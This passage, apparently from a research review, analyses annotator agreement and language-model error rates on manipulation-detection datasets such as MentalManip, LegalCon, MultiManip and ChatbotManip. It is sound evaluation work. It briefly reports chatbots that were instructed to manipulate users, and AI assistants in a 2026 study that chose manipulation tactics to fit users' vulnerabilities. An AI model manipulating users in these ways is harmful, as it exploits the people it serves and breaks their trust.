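| ChatbotManip | 3 per conversation | 100 | Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 |
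| MultiManip | 5 per dialogue | 220 | Fleiss' kappa over 12 labels | 0.429 |

LegalCon's kappa of 0.68 is the highest in the table, but the conditions favoured agreement. The four annotators had designed the labelling scheme themselves. Sheshanarayana and colleagues checked agreement only after labelling the collection and trying to exclude dialogues without a majority label. If the 100 test dialogues came from what remained, the most disputed cases had already been removed. Cohen's kappa also compares only two people at a time, and the researchers do not explain how they got one figure from four annotators.

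Khanna and colleagues calculated MultiManip's agreement score of 0.429 over twelve labels, the eleven tactics plus "non-manipulative", so two annotators who both saw manipulation but named different tactics counted as disagreeing. The score therefore doesn't directly measure agreement on whether manipulation was present. Annotators could also choose several labels, which the standard formula does not allow for, and Khanna and colleagues do not say how they handled this.

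The vote counts suggest less agreement than the kappa of 0.429. Dialogues labelled non-manipulative received that label from an average of 3.02 out of five annotators, so about two typically saw manipulation. In manipulative dialogues, the tactic with the most votes usually had two or three. If each annotator had given a single label, votes this scattered would produce a kappa well below 0.429.

### Why ChatbotManip has two such different scores

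Contro and colleagues had three people annotate each of 100 chatbot conversations. They report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61 for the general judgment of manipulation, and a Gwet's AC1 of 0.80 for the same judgment. The difference lies in the expected agreement. If *p* is the share of "yes" votes, the two coefficients estimate it as follows:

- Alpha uses *p*² + (1 − *p*)², as Fleiss' kappa does. (It has a small correction for sample size, which hardly matters here.)
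- AC1 uses 2*p*(1 − *p*).

When "yes" and "no" votes are equally common, expected agreement is 0.5 under both formulas. As the votes become lopsided, alpha's expected agreement rises and AC1's falls. The table shows how this changes the two scores when actual agreement stays at 87% of conversations.

| Share of "yes" votes | Expected (alpha) | Alpha | Expected (AC1) | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
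| 78% | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.84 |

The middle row is close to ChatbotManip. If the annotations were plain yes-or-no answers, the two published figures together imply that about 78% of the votes were "yes" and that pairs of annotators agreed about 87% of the time. A high share of "yes" votes is expected, because most of the conversations came from models that had been told to manipulate.

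Contro and colleagues consider AC1 more robust for a collection like theirs. Alpha can indeed be low even when agreement is high. In the bottom row, people who agree on 87% of cases score only 0.28, because alpha is calculated as if nearly all of that agreement could be luck. But AC1 can be far too high. Two people who say "yes" to 90% of conversations at random, without reading any, would agree 82% of the time and score 0 on alpha but 0.78 on AC1.

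Agreement scores are comparable between datasets only when they use the same coefficient. ChatbotManip's 0.80 and MentalManip's 0.596 are different coefficients, so the gap between them does not show that manipulation by chatbots is much easier to recognise. From the published counts, MentalManip's AC1 would be about 0.67 and ReaMent's about 0.60. ChatbotManip's annotators probably agreed somewhat more often, but their alpha or kappa is almost the same as MentalManip's.

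### Who is manipulating, and how?

Agreement falls as the questions become more specific. In LegalCon, it drops from 0.68 on whether a dialogue is manipulative to 0.59 on who the primary manipulator is. Agreement on the tactics is 0.41, but this figure is a Krippendorff's alpha, so it isn't strictly comparable with the other two. Annotators answered the last two questions only for dialogues they had marked as manipulative, so they disagreed about the manipulator and the tactics even when they agreed that there was manipulation.

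ChatbotManip has separate figures for each tactic:

| Tactic | Alpha | AC1 |
|---|---|---|
| Peer pressure | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| Fear enhancement | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Gaslighting | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Reciprocity pressure (doing a small favour to create an obligation) | 0.29 | 0.74 |
| Emotional blackmail | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Guilt-tripping | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Negging (making someone feel bad about themselves so that they comply) | 0.17 | 0.50 |

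Agreement was lowest for negging as measured by alpha and for gaslighting as measured by AC1, and guilt-tripping scored low on both. If the guilt-tripping figures come from yes-or-no answers, pairs of annotators disagreed about it in roughly one conversation out of three. The wide gap between the two coefficients for emotional blackmail suggests that annotators rarely saw it and mostly agreed that it was absent, but did not agree very well on where it was present.

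For gaslighting, AC1 (0.24) is lower than alpha (0.38). This cannot happen with yes-or-no answers, because alpha's expected agreement exceeds AC1's by (2*p* − 1)², which is never negative. The annotators answered on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Contro and colleagues turned the averages into yes-or-no labels to train their models, but they do not say which form of the answers they used to measure agreement. If alpha gave partial credit for neighbouring answers, such as "agree" and "strongly agree", and AC1 did not, that could explain the gaslighting result. It would also mean that the 87% worked out above is only a rough guide.

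The low agreement on gaslighting matters for anyone who wants to detect it automatically. Annotators disagreed about which conversations contained gaslighting even though they knew its definition. To qualify, they had to score 100% on a test that asked them to match tactics to their definitions.

Annotators of IMPACTeen, the Polish collection about influence on teenagers, answered many different questions, which helps show where they find it hard to agree. For the graded answers, Szczęsny and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones. It was 0.414 for how clearly influence was present, 0.303 for how openly the speaker showed their intention, 0.143 for how serious the consequences might be, and 0.680 for how strongly the other person resisted. For whether that person finally gave in, an ordinary Cohen's kappa was 0.914, excluding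 the many answers of "hard to assess".

Readers agreed quite well about what happened in a conversation, but much less about what the speaker meant or what harm it might do. Judging whether a conversation is manipulative depends heavily on that intent and potential harm.

### What the annotators and researchers reported

Wang and colleagues noticed that some annotators set a higher threshold for manipulation than others. Such differences are clearer in *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark of manipulative behaviour by language models. Its annotators gave total manipulation scores for 1,680 dialogues, and some used a range from 0 to 120 while others scored quite differently, even within one group. The researchers rescaled each person's scores to the same average and spread before analysing them. A single "yes" or "no" can't be adjusted in this way because it doesn't show how far a dialogue was from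 the annotator's threshold.

The students also found it harder to select tactics when the speakers in a MentalManip dialogue were manipulating each other. In MultiManip, the difficulty often came from several strategies being used at once. One conversation its annotators found hard is an argument between *Survivor* contestants in which one asks, "Do you want to ask me that question again?" The question could be a veiled threat, a show of anger or just irritation.

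Khanna and colleagues give two conflicting accounts of which tactics were difficult. In one, anger was straightforward and feigning innocence was a challenge. In the other, feigning innocence was fairly easy and anger was particularly hard, because people express it through the voice. The votes fit the first account better: brandishing anger averaged 2.77 votes out of five, the highest of any tactic, and feigning innocence averaged 1.78, the lowest. Because transcripts leave out the voice, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) turned a text dataset into synthetic spoken dialogues in *Detecting Mental Manipulation in Speech via Synthetic Multi-Speaker Dialogue*.

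Fatigue is a more worrying source of disagreement. The MentalManip students reported that long sessions made them oversensitive, so a label could depend partly on whether a dialogue came up early or late in a session. The MultiManip annotators also warned that people may start to overestimate manipulation if they see too few harmless conversations. Nearly all of MentalManip's candidate dialogues had been selected because they looked manipulative, so its students faced this risk too.

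Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026), in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, tested whether judgments drift in this way. Each IMPACTeen annotator labelled the same 30 texts twice, about three weeks apart, without access to their earlier answers. The annotators marked 1,821 influence techniques in total the first time and 1,816 the second. Psychologists and communication experts marked slightly more the second time, and the teenagers, parents and teachers slightly fewer. This is reassuring, but each of these annotators read only about 200 different texts over four weeks, while the MentalManip students had about 800 dialogues each.

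### Does confidence help?

In MentalManip, annotators who rated themselves more confident on average did not agree more with other annotators. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.21), but with only 17 annotators it is indistinguishable from zero. Wang and colleagues observed that some people habitually chose 4 or 5 out of 5, while others chose 2 or 3 whenever they had any doubt. Because the correlation compares different annotators, it doesn't show whether a given person's confident answers are more reliable than their hesitant ones.

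With practice, the IMPACTeen annotators became more confident, and their average certainty rose from 3.67 to 3.92 out of 5 between the two rounds. But their agreement on techniques barely changed. Alpha rose from 0.319 to 0.327, a difference that Markiewicz and colleagues found was not statistically significant.

Gao and colleagues tried to combine confidence and agreement in a single score for each ReaMent dialogue. They divided the summed confidence ratings of the annotators in the majority by the sum for all three annotators. If two annotators with confidence 3 outvote one with confidence 5, the score is 6/11, or 0.55. Across the collection, the mean is 0.87, the first quartile is 0.64 and the median is 1.00. They take this as a sign that annotators agreed with high confidence on most dialogues.

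The score cannot support that conclusion, because a unanimous dialogue scores 1 even if all three annotators were very uncertain: the ratings cancel out. Since two-thirds of the dialogues are unanimous, the median had to be 1.00. If every annotator had given the same confidence rating every time, the mean would have been 0.89 and the first quartile 0.67, so the confidence ratings have very little effect on these figures.

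The scores do raise some doubt about the majority labels. Only the 1,645 split dialogues can score below 1, so a first quartile of 0.64 means that about 1,250 of them scored 0.64 or less. A score below two-thirds means that the outvoted annotator was more confident than the average of the other two, which on these figures happened in about three-quarters of the split dialogues. The dissenters may have had good reasons. But each group of three annotators worked together on a whole share of the collection, so the pattern could also come from a few habitually confident people who often disagreed with their groups.

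### Mistakes, or different ideas of manipulation?

The annotators may disagree because they share one idea of manipulation but apply it carelessly, or because they consistently apply different ideas. Kappa does not distinguish between these explanations, as two invented cases show.

If every dialogue had a correct answer and three annotators each independently got one in ten wrong, they would split on 27% of dialogues. With about 70% of the dialogues truly manipulative, their kappa would be about 0.60, as in MentalManip.

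In the other case, three annotators make no mistakes and rank 100 dialogues in the same order, from least to most manipulative, but they set different thresholds for calling a dialogue manipulative. The strictest annotator labels 53 of them manipulative, another labels 66, and the most lenient labels 80. They disagree on the 27 dialogues between the strictest and most lenient thresholds, and kappa is again 0.60.

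The difference has consequences for the labels. If the trouble is random mistakes, a majority vote repairs most of them: with an error rate of one in ten, the majority would be wrong on only about 3% of dialogues. If the trouble is thresholds, there is no error to repair, and the majority label is simply the opinion of whoever stands in the middle. A stricter or more lenient group of students would have produced a different dataset. (Both kinds of disagreement also limit how closely any model can be expected to match the labels.)

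Labelling the same dialogues twice can help show whether annotators disagree because they hold different ideas of manipulation or because they are guessing. Someone with a firm but unusual idea of it will agree with themselves but not with others, while someone who is guessing will agree with neither. None of the English collections reports such a test. The closest evidence again comes from Markiewicz and colleagues, whose annotators agreed with their own earlier choice of techniques at an average alpha of 0.442, compared with about 0.32 between different people. They were therefore far from consistent, and agreed with themselves not much more than with each other. On average, they kept about 65% of the techniques they had originally marked.

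Some of the changes annotators made to their labels may have been improvements. Markiewicz and colleagues found that models did slightly better when given the later labels as examples than when given the earlier ones, and that annotators tended to replace vague techniques such as "liking" with more specific ones. Experts were more consistent than non-experts, both with their own earlier labels (0.514 against 0.394) and with one another (about 0.4 against 0.29). Expertise seems to remove some noise, but even experts agreed with themselves more than with one another, so some of the disagreement was probably about what counts as manipulation.

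This evidence comes from a choice among 20 overlapping techniques, where it is easy to waver between two that both fit. It suggests that many disagreements over tactics, including those in LegalCon and ChatbotManip, arise because individual annotators' choices are unstable. People may be more consistent when judging only whether a dialogue is manipulative. The case for real differences between annotators is stronger there, because researchers saw them use different thresholds, and in ReaMent the person in the minority was usually the more confident one. Philosophers also disagree about what manipulation is, so a one-sentence definition was unlikely to bring a group of students to agreement.

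## How often do language models miss manipulation, or report it where annotators saw none?

Wang and colleagues ran the first tests on MentalManip in 2024. They started with the 899 dialogues in the consensus subset that all three annotators had judged free of manipulation. GPT-4 Turbo, one of OpenAI's strongest models at the time, labelled 312 of them (35%) manipulative. Llama-2-13B labelled 879 manipulative, and the smaller Llama-2-7B labelled 895.

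The prompt did not define mental manipulation, because Wang and colleagues wanted a broad, simple question of the kind a real user might ask. The models had to rely on what they had learned about manipulation in training, whereas the students who labelled the dialogues had completed tutorials and received written instructions.

### GPT-4 Turbo on the full test set

The next test also included manipulative dialogues. These are GPT-4 Turbo's zero-shot results on the 583 test dialogues from the consensus subset:

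| | GPT-4 Turbo: "manipulative" | GPT-4 Turbo: "not manipulative" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled manipulative | 272 | 127 | 399 |
| Labelled non-manipulative | 73 | 111 | 184 |

The model missed 127 of the 399 manipulative dialogues (32%) and flagged 73 of the 184 non-manipulative ones (40%). It flagged a slightly smaller share, 35%, of all 899 non-manipulative dialogues, but with only 184 cases a gap of that size can easily be chance.

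GPT-4 Turbo classified 383 dialogues correctly, an accuracy of 65.7%. Answering "manipulative" every time would have been correct for 399, or 68.4%. Llama-2-13B did almost exactly that and scored 69.6%. Macro F1 ranks the two models more sensibly, with 0.63 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.45 for Llama-2-13B. GPT-4 Turbo flagged manipulative dialogues considerably more often than harmless ones, so its answers were somewhat informative, though less than one would want from a detector.

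GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell to 63.2% on the majority version of MentalManip, which adds the dialogues on which annotators split two to one. Another model in the experiment never answered "manipulative" and was right 28% of the time, so always answering "manipulative" would have scored 72%.

Most of the extra errors were misses. The miss rate rose from 32% to 37%, while the false positive rate, derived from the published precision and recall, barely changed, at about 37%. If GPT-4 Turbo missed the unanimous dialogues at the same rate as before, it would have missed roughly half of the manipulative dialogues on which annotators had split. This estimate is rough because the two test sets contain different dialogues, but it suggests that the model often labeled dialogues non-manipulative when one of the three annotators had done the same.

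### Oversensitive, or not sensitive enough?

Researchers drew opposite conclusions from very similar results. Wang and colleagues described the models as hypersensitive. Ma, Na and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Conversational Mental Manipulation with Intent-Aware Prompting*, thought the main problem was missed manipulation. They wrote that the false negative rate was about double the false positive rate, and they designed a new prompt to reduce false negatives.

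They tested gpt-4-1106-preview, the preview release of GPT-4 Turbo, on a random 30% of the consensus subset. With a zero-shot prompt, it made 187 misses and 96 false positives. There were more misses because the sample contained more than twice as many manipulative dialogues as non-manipulative ones. The published recall and accuracy imply about 605 manipulative dialogues and 270 non-manipulative ones, which gives a miss rate of 31% and a false positive rate of about 36%, close to the 32% and 40% in the earlier test.

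GPT-4 Turbo was wrong about roughly a third of the manipulative dialogues and a third of the non-manipulative ones, so neither description of it is quite right. Which error matters more depends on how the model is used. Ma and colleagues consider a miss much worse, because early detection could help protect someone's mental health, though they accept that false positives may have "therapeutic costs". Wrongly warning people that their partner is manipulating them could also do harm, and most of a tool's warnings would be wrong if manipulation were rare in the conversations it processed.

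### Do the models mistake rudeness for manipulation?

Wang and colleagues suggest that profanity and other toxic language explain the false positives. When they tried ChatGPT and GPT-4, the models tended to call dialogues with such language manipulative, even when nobody in them intended to manipulate anyone. According to Dartmouth, the smaller models were especially prone to this.

This explanation is plausible and could also account for some of the misses. A model that relies on rudeness as a clue would flag an ordinary shouting match and miss a manipulative compliment. But Wang and colleagues present it as an observation from using the models. They do not report how many of GPT-4 Turbo's 312 false positives contained profanity, or whether profanity was less common in the 587 dialogues it correctly labeled non-manipulative. Without that comparison, it is hard to say how much of the error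 comes from toxic language.

To compare the 383 test dialogues that GPT-4 Turbo got right with the 200 it got wrong, they converted each dialogue into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and plotted the results in two dimensions. The right and wrong answers were thoroughly mixed. If most errors came from one recognisable type of dialogue, such as abusive rows, one might expect them to cluster, but a two-dimensional plot loses a lot of detail and could hide such a pattern.

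When Wang and colleagues searched the film corpus, GPT-4 Turbo flagged at least 65% of the 4,000 dialogues they eventually kept, since at most 1,406 could have entered through a stock phrase alone. It later flagged only about 56% of the test set drawn from those 4,000. Between the two runs, the researchers had reworded some of the dialogues and replaced profanity with milder language, which could explain the drop if the profanity had triggered the original flags. Random variation in the model's answers or an update to the model might also explain it.

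### Later models on films and web videos

Gao and colleagues, who made ReaMent, tested a wider range of models on both MentalManip and their own collection. They published precision and recall for each model but not false positive rates, which have to be derived:

false positive rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision × (manipulative dialogues / non-manipulative dialogues)

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, had a recall of 0.988 and a precision of 0.730 on MentalManip's consensus subset, so it missed 1.2% of the manipulative dialogues. The subset has 2,016 manipulative and 899 non-manipulative dialogues, so the false positive rate is 0.988 × 0.270/0.730 × 2,016/899, or 82%. These two error rates imply an accuracy of 73.9%, which is the figure Gao and colleagues report.

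The table gives the error rates of eight models given no worked examples or extra training. All the false positive rates are derived in this way except GPT-4 Turbo's on MentalManip, which comes from the counts above. The derived rates could be off by a couple of points, since the mix of dialogues in a test set can differ slightly from that in the whole collection. GPT-4o's results on MentalManip come from *Enhanced Detection of Conversational Mental Manipulation Through Advanced Prompting Techniques* (2024).

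| Model | MentalManip: miss rate | MentalManip: false positive rate | ReaMent: miss rate | ReaMent: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32% | 40% | 12% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 72% | 18% | 71% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 55% | 37% | 50% |
| Llama-3-70B | 13% | 61% | 6% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1% | 82% | 6% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38% | 36% | 61% | 32% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 6% | 83% | 5% | 84% |
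| MiniCPM3-4B | Under 1% | 97% | Under 1% | 98% |

The last three models in the table have only three to four billion parameters each, but they behave very differently. MiniCPM3-4B flagged nearly everything, much as the Llama-2 models had. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B missed 61% of the manipulative dialogues in ReaMent, so small size alone does not make a model oversensitive. DeepSeek-R1 is far larger than all three, yet it flagged more than four-fifths of the harmless dialogues in both collections.

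All the models had poor accuracy on ReaMent. Always answering "manipulative" would score about 70.4%. DeepSeek-R1 (70.9%), GPT-4 Turbo (70.8%) and Llama-3-70B (70.8%) beat that by less than one percentage point, while GPT-4o (66.3%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (58.7%) scored below it.

Models' errors changed in different ways between film scripts and web videos. Llama-3-70B missed less manipulation in the web videos but produced more false positives. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's miss rate rose from 14% to 37%, while its false positive rate fell slightly. GPT-4 Turbo seems to have changed the most, but different researchers ran its two tests, so part of the difference could come from the prompt or settings.

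### GPT-5 Chat and Claude Haiku 4.5

In January 2026, Gao and colleagues published a revision of their paper with results for two newer models, both released in the second half of 2025. GPT-5 Chat is the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI used for ordinary conversation in ChatGPT, and Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small, fast model from Anthropic.

On MentalManip, GPT-5 Chat missed only about 4% of the manipulative dialogues, but its false positive rate was close to 80%. Claude Haiku 4.5's false positive rate was lower, at around 64%. On ReaMent, GPT-5 Chat's was close to 85%, about the same as DeepSeek-R1's. (These rates are also derived from precision, recall and class counts.)

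On a test set like the one used for GPT-4 Turbo in 2024, GPT-5 Chat's error rates would produce about 16 misses and 147 false positives, compared with GPT-4 Turbo's 127 misses and 73 false positives. Total errors would fall from 200 to about 163 and accuracy would rise from 66% to 72%, even though GPT-5 Chat would wrongly flag about twice as many harmless dialogues. Accuracy would improve because manipulative dialogues outnumber harmless ones by more than two to one, so a drop in the miss rate raises accuracy more than an equal rise in the false positive rate lowers it. Accuracy alone would therefore make GPT-5 Chat look like the better detector and hide the increase in false positives.

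On film dialogue, the newer models tested missed less manipulation than GPT-4 Turbo but reported much more of it where annotators saw none. The trend from older to newer models is not steady, however. GPT-3.5, older than GPT-4 Turbo, missed 17% of the manipulative dialogues in the *Enhanced Detection of Conversational Mental Manipulation Through Advanced Prompting Techniques* test and flagged 60% of the non-manipulative ones. GPT-4o had a higher false positive rate in 2024 than Claude Haiku 4.5 did a year later. GPT-4 Turbo may just have been less likely than most models to answer "yes".

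It is also hard to tell whether the newer models are any better at distinguishing the two kinds of dialogue. A simple measure is the gap between the share of manipulative dialogues a model flags and the share of harmless ones. The gap is 28 points for GPT-4 Turbo (68% against 40%) and about 16 for GPT-5 Chat (96% against 80%). The smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-5 Chat is worse at telling them apart, because the gap shrinks as a model gets closer to flagging everything and both shares approach 100%. A model could rank the dialogues by how manipulative they are as well as GPT-4 Turbo does, or better, and still have a smaller gap because it has a lower threshold for answering "yes". To find out, researchers would need to ask for a score on a scale instead of a yes or no, then check how well the scores separate the two groups at different thresholds.

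The toxicity explanation fits these results less well than it fitted those from 2024. A model that mainly reacted to rude language would miss much of the polite manipulation in MentalManip, whose tactics include charm and seduction. GPT-5 Chat misses almost nothing, so it must be flagging polite manipulation too. It probably applies a much broader definition of manipulation than the annotators did. Film characters often flatter, tease, bargain with or pressure each other, so a model asked whether a dialogue contains "elements of" manipulation can usually find some.

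These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so their error rates are not reliable estimates for the leading models of late 2026. A more recent test, *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026), includes language models as zero-shot judges, but they judge AI assistants' replies to users, which is a different task from reading a conversation between two people. It also includes much simpler detectors that only count words. The best of these reached an average accuracy of 64% on the assistants' replies, where guessing would get 50%. At least in that setting, counting words detects some manipulation but misses a lot.

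### In court, GPT-5 Chat makes the opposite mistake

On LegalCon, the courtroom collection, GPT-5 Chat misses more than half of the manipulative dialogues, but its false positive rate is only about 5%, compared with about 80% on the film dialogues. Nearly all of the courtroom dialogues it flags are labelled manipulative.

Models may miss manipulation in LegalCon partly because its courtroom dialogues are typically more than ten times as long as those in ReaMent, and a manipulative remark may be easier to overlook in a long exchange. LegalCon's labels also cover much ordinary advocacy, so a model asked about "mental manipulation" could reasonably answer no when a plaintiff merely stresses the helpful facts. In that case, some of the misses would come from differing definitions of manipulation.

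But LegalCon does not make every model cautious. Sheshanarayana and colleagues tested two small models on it, Llama-3.1-8B from Meta and Mistral-7B from the French company Mistral. Their published figures fit only a test set of about 156 dialogues, 95 of them manipulative, and the counts can be worked out from there:

| Zero-shot on LegalCon | Manipulative dialogues missed | Harmless dialogues flagged | Correct answers |
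|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 of 95 (40%) | 23 of 61 (38%) | 95 of 156 |
| Mistral-7B | 6 of 95 (6%) | 55 of 61 (90%) | 95 of 156 |

(The 156 dialogues are 15% of 1,038, the smaller of the two published sizes of LegalCon, so Sheshanarayana and colleagues may have run their own experiments on that version.)

Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B each got 95 answers right, an accuracy of 60.9%, which is also what a detector would score by answering "manipulative" every time. Mistral-7B came close to doing that, while Llama-3.1-8B's errors were spread about evenly over the two classes. Accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer either model, although in practice Mistral-7B would flag nearly every hearing and Llama-3.1-8B would miss two in five manipulative hearings.

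### Different prompts

Differences in prompts are another reason to compare results across studies carefully. Wang and colleagues allowed only a "yes" or "no". Gao and colleagues asked the small models they trained the same question, but also asked for a rationale. Asking for a rationale might make a model more careful, or it might make the model more likely to read manipulation into a dialogue.

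The LegalCon prompt is further from the original. Sheshanarayana and colleagues told the model that it was a "manipulation detection expert" and asked whether "any manipulation" was present. Calling the model an expert suggests that there is manipulation to detect, as do the prompt's questions about the manipulator and the tactics. "Any manipulation" is also broader than "mental manipulation", and closer to what the LegalCon annotators were labelling. All of this should make a "yes" more likely, which may partly explain why Mistral-7B flagged 90% of the harmless dialogues. The same prompt did not have that effect on Llama-3.1-8B.

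GPT-5 Chat's results are therefore the best evidence that a model's tendency to miss manipulation or to report it falsely depends on the dataset, because one group of researchers tested the same model on all three. Results on the recordings that Chen and colleagues made from written dialogues also support this. Models rarely raised false alarms on the audio but missed much more manipulation than they did in text.

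## Can models say which tactic is used, and who is using it?

Models are worse at naming tactics than at detecting manipulation. On MentalManip, GPT-4 Turbo gave the right yes-or-no answer 66% of the time but listed the right tactics only 11% of the time. Part of that gap comes from stricter scoring when the answer is a list.

### Scoring a list of tactics

Suppose annotators mark a dialogue with intimidation and accusation, and a model names intimidation, accusation, denial and playing the victim.

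Exact-match accuracy gives the model 0 here, the same as if all four of its tactics had been wrong.

The two sets contain four different tactics and share two of them, so the Jaccard coefficient is 2/4, or 0.5. If the annotators and the model agree that there is no manipulation, both sets are empty, and researchers usually count that as a perfect match.

Precision in this example is 2/4 and recall is 2/2. Dividing recall by precision gives the number of tactics the model named for each one the annotators marked, here two. The same division works on published scores and shows whether a model names too many tactics or too few.

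### GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-2 on MentalManip

Wang and colleagues gave the models definitions of all eleven tactics and asked only for the names of those used. These are the results on the consensus subset, with precision and recall pooled over all tactics:

| Model and prompt | Precision | Recall | Exact match | Tactics named per tactic marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, zero-shot | 0.311 | 0.618 | 11.1% | 2.0 |
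| GPT-4 Turbo, few-shot | 0.387 | 0.533 | 22.4% | 1.4 |
| Llama-2-13B, zero-shot | 0.174 | 0.448 | 2.5% | 2.6 |
| Llama-2-13B, few-shot | 0.324 | 0.283 | 20.5% | 0.9 |

When given no examples, GPT-4 Turbo named twice as many tactics as the annotators had marked, and more than two-thirds of the tactics it named were wrong. The prompt set no limit on the number of tactics, whereas each annotator could choose at most three.

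Giving GPT-4 Turbo two worked examples doubled its exact-match score but raised its micro F1 only from 0.414 to 0.449. Llama-2-13B's exact-match score rose eightfold, but its macro F1 fell from 0.233 to 0.193. The examples probably taught the models more about how long an answer should be than about how to recognise each tactic.

GPT-4 Turbo's zero-shot errors differed a great deal from one tactic to another:

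| Tactic | Precision | Recall | Times named per labelled case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing the victim role | 6% | 88% | 16 |
| Playing the servant role | 14% | 100% | 7.2 |
| Denial | 18% | 86% | 4.8 |
| Feigning innocence | 18% | 82% | 4.5 |
| Rationalization | 20% | 79% | 3.9 |
| Evasion | 21% | 71% | 3.4 |
| Intimidation | 48% | 86% | 1.8 |
| Shaming or belittlement | 47% | 71% | 1.5 |
| Accusation | 45% | 53% | 1.2 |
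| Persuasion or seduction | 78% | 40% | 0.5 |
| Brandishing anger | 54% | 26% | 0.5 |

The smallest whole numbers that fit the published scores for playing the victim are 8 dialogues with that label and about 125 to which the model applied it, including 7 of the 8.

Whether a line counts as denial, feigning innocence or playing the victim depends on facts outside the conversation. "I never touched your money" is honest if it is true, and a complaint about being hurt is manipulative only if the speaker exaggerates the hurt or uses it to distract from something. A few lines of film dialogue seldom include those facts. GPT-4 Turbo may have named these tactics whenever someone protested or complained, without much evidence that the protest was false.

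Some of the excess probably arises because two annotators had to agree on a tactic for it to be labeled. If only one saw denial, the label was dropped, and a model that answered "denial" was marked wrong. Annotators of other datasets often disagreed about tactics, so this may have happened often. A sixteenfold excess is still hard to explain this way.

GPT-4 Turbo missed 60% of the instances of persuasion or seduction and 74% of the instances of brandished anger. Its sparing use of the persuasion label is understandable, since the label is so broad, and it was right 78% of the time when it used it. The missed anger is more surprising, because Wang and colleagues thought models were too quick to treat hostile language as manipulation. The model may have labeled angry outbursts as intimidation or shaming, both of which it named too often, but the published scores don't show which tactics it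 confused with each other.

The results for victims' vulnerabilities were similar. Zero-shot GPT-4 Turbo found 79% of the labelled vulnerabilities, but only 37% of those it named were correct. It did best on dependency (precision 64%, recall 81%) and named naivety and over-responsibility nearly four times as often as the annotators had. GPT-4 Turbo got the whole set of vulnerabilities right 9% of the time zero-shot and 27% of the time with two examples. Zero-shot Llama-2-13B never did.

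### Later tests on MentalManip

Khanna and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on MentalManip's tactics as well as on their own collection. It matched the annotators' full set of tactics 2% of the time with no examples and 4% with two. It named denial about 20 times as often as the annotators did, and evasion about 30 times as often. GPT-4 Turbo also overused denial, but Llama, unlike GPT-4 Turbo, found no cases of playing the victim or playing the servant.

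Their paper also lists scores for GPT-4o on MentalManip, but these are doubtful and should not count as a new test. All eight zero-shot and few-shot figures match, apart from rounding, those Wang and colleagues had published for GPT-4 Turbo. A separate breakdown lists GPT-4o's zero-shot recall as 10% or less on every tactic, which is incompatible with the overall recall of 62%.

Abdidizaji, Kowsher and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Detection of Implicit Influential Patterns in Conversations via Data Augmentation*, fine-tuned three small Llama 3 models on MentalManip. The best exact-match scores were 35.7% for tactics and 44.6% for vulnerabilities. They present these as improvements of 33 and 43 percentage points over a Llama-2-13B that Wang and colleagues fine-tuned in 2024, which scored only 2.9% and 0.8%. In the same experiments, a fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model,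 scored 26.4% and 44.5%. The improvement over RoBERTa is about 9 points for tactics and almost nothing for vulnerabilities.

Every model in these tactic tests dates from 2024 or earlier, and the choice of benchmarks has changed little. In March 2026, Shen and colleagues still listed MentalManip, LegalCon, MultiManip and ChatbotManip as the work on manipulation in dialogue. Research on AI assistants has since begun to link tactics with users' vulnerabilities. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, the assistants used a different dominant tactic for each vulnerability.

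### MultiManip's unreliable scores

Khanna and colleagues report these results on MultiManip:

| Model and prompt | "Acc." | Precision | Recall | "F1" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o, few-shot | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, zero-shot | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, few-shot | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.13 |

The caption under the original table swaps the two measures, defining "Acc." as macro F1 and "F1" as accuracy, but the paper's text uses both headings in their normal sense.

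The scores are inconsistent under either reading. F1 can never be higher than the ordinary average of precision and recall, even for scores averaged over several tactics, as long as the researchers average all three measures in the same way. GPT-4o's few-shot precision and recall allow an F1 of at most 0.20, but the table lists 0.22. For zero-shot Llama-3.1-8B the limit is 0.23, but the table lists 0.29. The full table has eight rows, including those for the paper's proposed prompting method. Five rows exceed the limit, or six if the two columns are swapped, as the caption implies.

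The accuracy figures are hard to interpret because Khanna and colleagues do not say whether the figures include the non-manipulative dialogues, which make up about half of MultiManip. If they do, a program that always answered "no manipulation" would score nearly 50%, well above GPT-4o's 39%.

The few-shot prompt could encourage a model to name too many tactics. Most manipulative dialogues in MultiManip have only one tactic label, but both examples in the prompt are manipulative and have three each, including feigning innocence and playing the servant role. In one, a contestant who might be voted out admits to feeling fairly uncomfortable and says that he tries to be honest with people.

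### Naming the manipulator in court

Sheshanarayana and colleagues published overall scores for how well Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B named the primary manipulator and the tactics in LegalCon. These scores also reflect how well the models recognized harmless dialogues, because a model that correctly finds no manipulation gets credit for naming no manipulator and no tactics.

The full matches on tactics must come almost entirely from harmless dialogues, because each model had about as many full matches as correct "no" answers. With a zero-shot prompt, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered "no" to 38 of the 61 harmless dialogues in the test set and had 38 full matches. Mistral-7B had 6 of each. With few-shot prompts, Llama had 20 correct "no" answers and 21 full matches, and Mistral had 33 and 34.

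The lower half of this table removes the correct "no" answers, on the assumption that each of them counted as a perfect match:

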